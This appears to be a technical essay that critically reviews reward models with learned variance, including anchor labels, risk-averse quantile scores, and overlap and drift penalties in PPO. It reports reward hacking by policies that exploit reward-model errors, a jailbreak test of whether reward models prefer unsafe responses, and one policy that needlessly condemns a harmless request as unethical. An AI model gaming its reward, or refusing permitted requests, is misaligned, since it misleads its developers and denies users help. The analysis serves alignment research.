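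The learned variance helps little on unfamiliar pairs. On PPE-P, the same two models pick the preferred response 58% to 59% of the time, but they are so overconfident that their cross-entropies, 0.94 and 0.88, are worse than that of always predicting one half. If the variance had reflected how much people differ on such pairs, it would have moved the Gaussian model's predictions towards one half.

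Training on soft labels usually helped more than learning a variance. On RewardBench, a 1B logistic model trained on PersonalLLM's majority labels had a cross-entropy of 1.28. Soft labels reduced this to 0.72, and also learning a variance reduced it only to 0.715. With MultiPref and the 8B model, the three figures were 0.90, 0.58 and 0.52. HelpSteer2 is an exception, since the 1B logistic model did slightly better with majority labels than with soft ones.

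### Where the anchors help

Adding anchor labels improves the Gaussian model in most settings. On RewardBench, the anchored model in the table is on average 5.0 points more accurate than the logistic model. Part of that gain comes from the 1B model on MultiPref, where the logistic model scored below chance and a logistic model trained on majority labels did as well as the anchored one. On PersonalLLM, however, the 1B anchored model was less accurate than both the logistic and plain Gaussian models, and on HelpSteer2 the 8B anchored model was less accurate than the plain Gaussian.

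On PPE-P, the anchored model is on average only 0.2 points more accurate than the logistic model. With MultiPref and the 3B model, it is less accurate, at 58.2% against 59.3%. Anchor labels from Skywork's reward model give better results on human preferences, with gains of up to 2.1 points over the logistic model.

Calibration improved more consistently. On PPE-P, the anchored model in the table had a lower cross-entropy than the logistic model in five of the six settings with 1B and 8B models. On HelpSteer3 with the 1B model, its cross-entropy was 0.75, much better than the logistic model's 0.88 but still worse than always predicting one half.

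Fang and colleagues also found that the anchors weakened the correlation between the learned means and standard deviations, which they interpret as separating the quality of a response from uncertainty about it. But random standard deviations would also weaken the correlation. *Diverging Preferences* had tested on human data whether the responses with large variances were the ones that divided annotators, but Fang and colleagues did not.

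### Identification or extra supervision

Fang and colleagues credit the improvement to the two anchor thresholds, which fix the shift and scale that comparisons do not determine. But neither the shift nor the scale affects the preference probabilities, so fixing them cannot by itself change a model's accuracy or cross-entropy on pairs of responses. Fixing them could help indirectly, for instance by making training more stable.

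The anchor labels also give the model a second opinion on the quality of each response, and the pattern of gains largely matches the quality of that opinion. Fang and colleagues tested the three judges on their own:

| Source of the anchor labels | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 93.1% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86.1% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.7% | 57.6% |

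DeepSeek-V4-Flash is better than most of the logistic models on RewardBench, and its labels bring large gains there. The 8B logistic model trained on HelpSteer2 already scored 87.1% on RewardBench, above Flash, and gained only half a point from its labels. On PPE-P, where Flash is no better than most of the logistic models, its labels bring almost no gain. Of the judges, Skywork's model predicts human preferences best, and its labels generally bring the largest gains in predicting them.

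Imitation of the judge does not fully explain these results. Skywork scored 93.1%, but its labels raised that same 8B model by only 0.9 points. Some anchored models also scored higher than the judge that labelled their data. For example, the 3B model trained on HelpSteer3 reached 83.8% with labels from a judge that scored 81.7%. These models may have combined what they learned from the judge and from the human votes.

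The judges are less likely to have supplied information about human disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, a language model judge named a winner in 73.8% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed. A judge that names a winner about equally often in both cases gives a reward model little help in telling them apart.

Fang and colleagues do not report a logistic model trained on the same anchor labels in either the main results or the appendix, although one would be simple to build. The probability that a response passes a threshold τ would be σ(r − τ), with the noise fixed, and the developer would add the resulting loss to the usual comparison loss. If this model gained as much as the anchored Gaussian model, the improvement would come from the extra labels and not from the learned variance. A Gaussian model with a single threshold would be another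 useful control, because it would receive much of the same information about quality but its scale would remain free.

Varying the number of anchor labels gives only indirect evidence. With half of the labels, the 1B anchored models still beat nearly all the baselines on RewardBench. This fits the idea that the labels only have to fix a shift and a scale for the whole dataset, but half of the labels is still thousands of opinions about quality. In the simulation, where the anchor labels came from the true distributions, the anchored model kept improving as the share of available labels rose from 10% to 100%. A small fraction of the labels should be enough to fix two numbers, so the continued improvement suggests that the labels also work as ordinary training data about each response.

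## Whether learned variance helps to train a policy

A learned variance that finds contested responses only roughly could still improve a policy, if it steers training away from responses with misleadingly high scores. The usual way to use it is the risk-averse score, a low quantile of the learned reward distribution:

r_q = r + Φ⁻¹(q) s,

where r is the mean, s is the standard deviation and q is the chosen quantile. When q is below one half, Φ⁻¹(q) is negative, so the score subtracts 1.28 standard deviations from the mean at q = 0.1 and 2.33 at q = 0.01. A developer can use r_q in place of the mean, either to pick the best of N samples or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

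Suppose a harmful answer's reward has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a refusal's reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer ranks higher by mean, but the refusal ranks higher by the 0.01 quantile (q = 0.01), where it scores −1.16 and the harmful answer scores −1.83.

### What the free scale changes

Comparisons don't determine the scale of each prompt's means and standard deviations. Multiplying them all by the same positive constant doesn't change which response has the highest risk-averse score, so it doesn't affect best-of-N selection.

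Reinforcement learning lacks this protection, because larger scores weaken the penalty (of strength λ) for drifting from the starting model. If the two answers above start out equally likely and λ is 1, the refusal's final probability is 0.66. It rises to 0.97 if c is 5, although both versions of the reward model fit the votes equally well. Rescaling all the scores to a fixed spread removes a constant shared by the whole dataset but not constants that differ by prompt.

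Rescaling leaves the order unchanged only because the score subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. If a developer subtracts half the variance instead, the harmful answer scores 0 and the refusal −0.125, so the harmful answer ranks higher. Doubling every mean and standard deviation changes these scores to −1 and −0.5, and the refusal then ranks higher. With this penalty, the free scale affects best-of-N selection too.

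### The jailbreak test

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the risk-averse score as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into complying with harmful requests. They reasoned that many jailbreaks exploit a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, so a model trained on both kinds of judgment should assign a high variance to the unsafe answer. They collected 187 pairs of responses from ChatGPT and Claude to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe response, and counted how often a reward model preferred the unsafe one.

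The training data was a modified version of the combined Anthropic dataset. In the original, the prompts revealed the labelling instruction because most of the harmful requests were in the harmlessness half. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction, which deliberately created much of the disagreement in this test.

The table gives the results, with q = 0.01 for the risk-averse scores. The last column shows how often each model agreed with annotators about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

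| Reward model | Preferred the unsafe response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Logistic, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Logistic, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Risk aversion lowered the Gaussian model's rate of ranking the unsafe response first by about ten percentage points, but half of that drop only made up for its mean being worse than the logistic score. On the same data, the risk-averse Gaussian model ranked the unsafe response first in 9 fewer of the 187 pairs than the logistic model did, which may be chance. The categorical model, which can represent split opinions, did so in 22 fewer pairs than the logistic model, which is stronger evidence of an improvement.

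Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a developer who knows which instruction each annotator followed could train separate helpfulness and harmlessness models and combine them. The risk-averse score is meant for cases where nobody recorded that information.

The researchers did not train a policy. They inferred that if a reward model prefers the unsafe response, a chatbot trained with that model would produce it. Choosing between two existing responses is also easier for a reward model than guiding a policy, because a policy can search for new responses with a high mean and a wrongly low variance.

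### Best-of-N selection and PPO

In 2026, Fang and colleagues tested how learned variance affects policy training, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters as the policy. The reward models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on MultiPref. A separate reward model, UltraRM-13B, supplied the "gold score", which stood in for human judgment.

For best-of-N selection, the policy generated 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and the reward models selected from N of them, for values of N from 1 to 64. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They trained the policy on 20,000 examples and tested it on the same 500 prompts.

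In best-of-N selection, the plain Gaussian model performed about as well as the logistic models, and the anchored models did better. Under PPO, the policies trained with the plain Gaussian model and with a logistic model trained on majority labels soon got worse. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. They do not list the policy trained with the soft-label logistic model among those that degraded quickly. That logistic model and the Gaussian one learned from the same votes, so learning a variance from comparisons seems to have made PPO less stable.

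One reason the two tests disagree is that best-of-N selection can't move far from the starting model. Its KL divergence from that model is at most log N − 1 + 1/N, or about 3.2 when N is 64. PPO has no such limit, so only the penalty keeps it close to the starting model. Fang and colleagues set the penalty's weight, λ, to 0.02. Under the ideal policy, a 0.1 lead in score then multiplies a response's odds by about 150. Doubling the reward model's scores raises this factor to about 22,000.

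The free scale may therefore explain part of the failure. The Gaussian model has no fixed scale, and the researchers found that majority labels give the logistic model larger margins than soft labels do, so both models that degraded could have had rewards too large for the penalty. The anchored models take their scale from the judge's thresholds. The published PPO settings list no rescaling of rewards. Repeating the experiment with every model's rewards rescaled to the same spread would show how much of the difference comes from scale.

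Fang and colleagues also tried risk-averse scores with the anchored model and found that lower quantiles gave higher average gold scores. They report this only for best-of-N selection, so their PPO results do not show whether a risk-averse reward would have prevented the degradation.

### A penalty for overlapping rewards

Sun, Cheng and colleagues added a penalty to PPO. Their model averages a logistic link over normally distributed rewards. The logistic noise is fixed, so it sets the scale of the rewards. With a margin of 1 between the mean rewards and a variance of 1 for each response, doubling the means and standard deviations raises the predicted probability from 0.68 to about 0.73, whereas in the probit model it would stay the same.

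The researchers split their preference data in half. They used one half to train the reward model for PPO and the other to train a validation model that stood in for the true reward. The policy, Qwen2.5-3B, received the reward r − 10u, where u is the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of up to 10,000 earlier responses.

With an ordinary logistic reward model, reward hacking began after about 1,500 training steps. With the overlap penalty, it began after about 3,000, and the policy reached a higher maximum validation reward. An ensemble of five logistic models delayed reward hacking only slightly. When a user asked how to get free clothes, the final policy trained with the logistic model condemned the question as unethical, while the one trained with the overlap penalty suggested thrift shops and online communities.

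Most of the improvement came from the penalty. Without it, the new model did only slightly better than the logistic one. A penalty ten times as large kept the policy from learning a stable strategy.

However, besides discouraging high variance, the overlap penalty can encourage the policy to pursue unusually high scores, which is odd for a defence against reward hacking. Suppose every reward has a standard deviation of 1 and all the earlier responses have a mean of 0. A new response with a mean of 3 overlaps them by 0.32, and one with a mean of 4 overlaps them by 0.14. The penalty falls from 3.2 to 1.4, so raising the mean by 1 raises the penalised reward by about 2.9, although the variance hasn't changed.

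The overlap also responds to both kinds of uncertainty. When the researchers flipped a growing share of the training labels, the average overlap rose until half the labels were wrong. On unfamiliar material, such as mathematics, legal questions and Japanese text, it was 48% to 110% higher than on ordinary chat. We cannot tell from the PPO results which of these responses delayed the reward hacking. If the experiments used the loss as printed in the paper, which lets votes affect the variance only indirectly, it is even less clear that the penalty reflected human disagreement.

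### Variance in the drift penalty

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) leaves the reward unchanged and uses its variance to adjust the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy maximises the average of

r(y) − βσ²(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀ is the starting model, σ²(y) is the variance of the estimated reward for response y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy can then move a long way to gain a reliable reward but has to stay close to π₀ where the reward is uncertain.

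According to the paper, the ideal policy is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/(βσ²(y))). This is correct only if all the responses to a prompt have the same variance. Take two equally likely responses with variances of 1 and 4, and let β be 1. If both rewards are 0, the formula gives each response a probability of 0.5. If both are 1, it gives the lower-variance response 0.68, although adding the same constant to every reward should make no difference. Maximising the objective directly gives that response 0.74 in both cases. The weighted penalty therefore favours low-variance responses even when the rewards are equal, as well as keeping the policy near its starting point.

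In the experiments with GPT-2, the variance was the spread among ten reward models trained on the same data. In those with Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model judged the aesthetic value of each text on behalf of a diverse population and returned an interval, which it was told to widen where people would disagree strongly. Neither source of variance was a Gaussian reward model trained on comparisons.

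For each of seven combinations of policy and reward source, the researchers trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-aware version. The table shows four of these combinations.

| Policy and reward source | Mean reward: ordinary | Variance-aware | Worse than the starting model: ordinary | Variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten reward models | 0.31 | 0.34 | 29% | 5% |
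| Mistral 7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09 | 33.06 | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.21 | 29.25 | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 46.01 | 46.00 | 29% | 24% |

In all seven combinations, the two methods' average rewards were statistically indistinguishable, but the variance-aware policies differed less from run to run and were less likely to end up worse than the starting model.

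A stronger penalty overall could produce much the same result. If a judge returns an interval 20 points wide, the variance is 20²/12, or about 33. In the algorithm as printed, the variance-aware penalty for that response is 33 times the ordinary one. Policies that stay close to the starting model will also differ little from each other. When the researchers narrowed the judge's scale from 1–100 to 1–10, the ordinary policies' variance fell from 4.5 to 1.8 times that of the variance-aware policies. They attribute this to the smaller differences between the responses' variances, but the narrower scale also shrinks the variances themselves, and therefore the penalty. Giving ordinary PPO a penalty of the same average size would distinguish between the two explanations.

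### Disagreement and model uncertainty

Penalising model uncertainty can raise the average quality of the chosen responses, because a search for high scores tends to find overestimates. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model's errors have variance 0.25 on familiar responses and 4 on unfamiliar ones. A familiar response with a score of 1 then has an expected true reward of 1/1.25, or 0.8. An unfamiliar response with a score of 3 has an expected true reward of 3/5, or 0.6, so the lower-scoring response is the better choice.

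Penalising disagreement, by contrast, can never raise the average reward when the means are correct. Suppose the reward model's means for two responses are exact, and the variances come only from differences between people. One response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the other has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At q = 0.1, the first scores −1.56 and the second −0.14. Choosing the second leaves fewer people very unhappy but lowers the average by 0.5.

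This helps to explain the best-of-N result with the anchored model. UltraRM gives each response a single score, which does not show whether people disagree about the response. If using lower quantiles raised the average gold score, the learned variance must have identified responses whose means were too high by UltraRM's standard. This is plausible because the anchor labels came from a single judge, and the variance partly measured how hard that judge was to predict. The gain therefore supports penalising the reward model's mistakes, but does not show that penalising disagreement helps.

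The validation model in the overlap experiment also gives one score per response. In variance-aware PPO, the spread of the ten reward models is model uncertainty. The judges' intervals are supposed to describe disagreement, but the experiment treats them as noise by drawing the training reward at random from the interval and taking the midpoint as the true reward. A policy then benefits from trusting wide intervals less, whether or not it is good to avoid responses that divide people.

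Only the jailbreak test penalised a variance that came mainly from conflicting judgments, and it did not train a policy. A more informative experiment would train policies with a penalty on ensemble spread, a penalty on annotator disagreement, both, or neither. Many people would then rate the policies' responses, so that researchers could compare the lowest ratings as well as the averages.

### Responses that a minority values highly

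Penalising disagreement may suppress responses that matter a great deal to a few people, even if the model measures the disagreement correctly. In the Pell Grant example, the grant answer is worth 9 for 20% of students and −1 for the rest, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 4. The answer without the grant is worth 0 for everyone. A Gaussian model with the correct mean and standard deviation gives the grant answer a score of −4.1 at q = 0.1, and scores it below the other answer at any quantile below about 0.40.

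The effect on a trained policy could be large. If the two answers start out equally likely and λ is 1, training on the mean gives the grant answer a probability of 0.73. Training on the risk-averse score gives it 0.016, so the chatbot would almost never mention the grant.

Risk aversion can also protect minorities from harmful answers, but the variance doesn't distinguish a minority that suffers greatly from one that benefits greatly. Suppose another answer has a value of 3 for 80% of students and −7 for the other 20%, perhaps because it gives them dangerous financial advice. Avoiding it seems sensible even though its mean value is 1. Its standard deviation is 4. The grant answer has the same mean and standard deviation, so the Gaussian model gives both answers the same score.

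A categorical model could distinguish the grant answer from the dangerous one if it learned the two distributions correctly. At q = 0.1, the grant answer would score −1 and the dangerous one −7. The grant answer would still score below the answer worth 0, because a low quantile does not depend on how much the people at the top of the distribution gain.

A risk-averse score is therefore easiest to justify when the dissenting annotators object to a harm, as in the jailbreak test. When the dissenters may be the people who most need the answer, a developer can use the variance to flag responses for review, as Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest. In the admissions example, a reviewer might decide that the chatbot should ask about a student's finances before choosing what to include.
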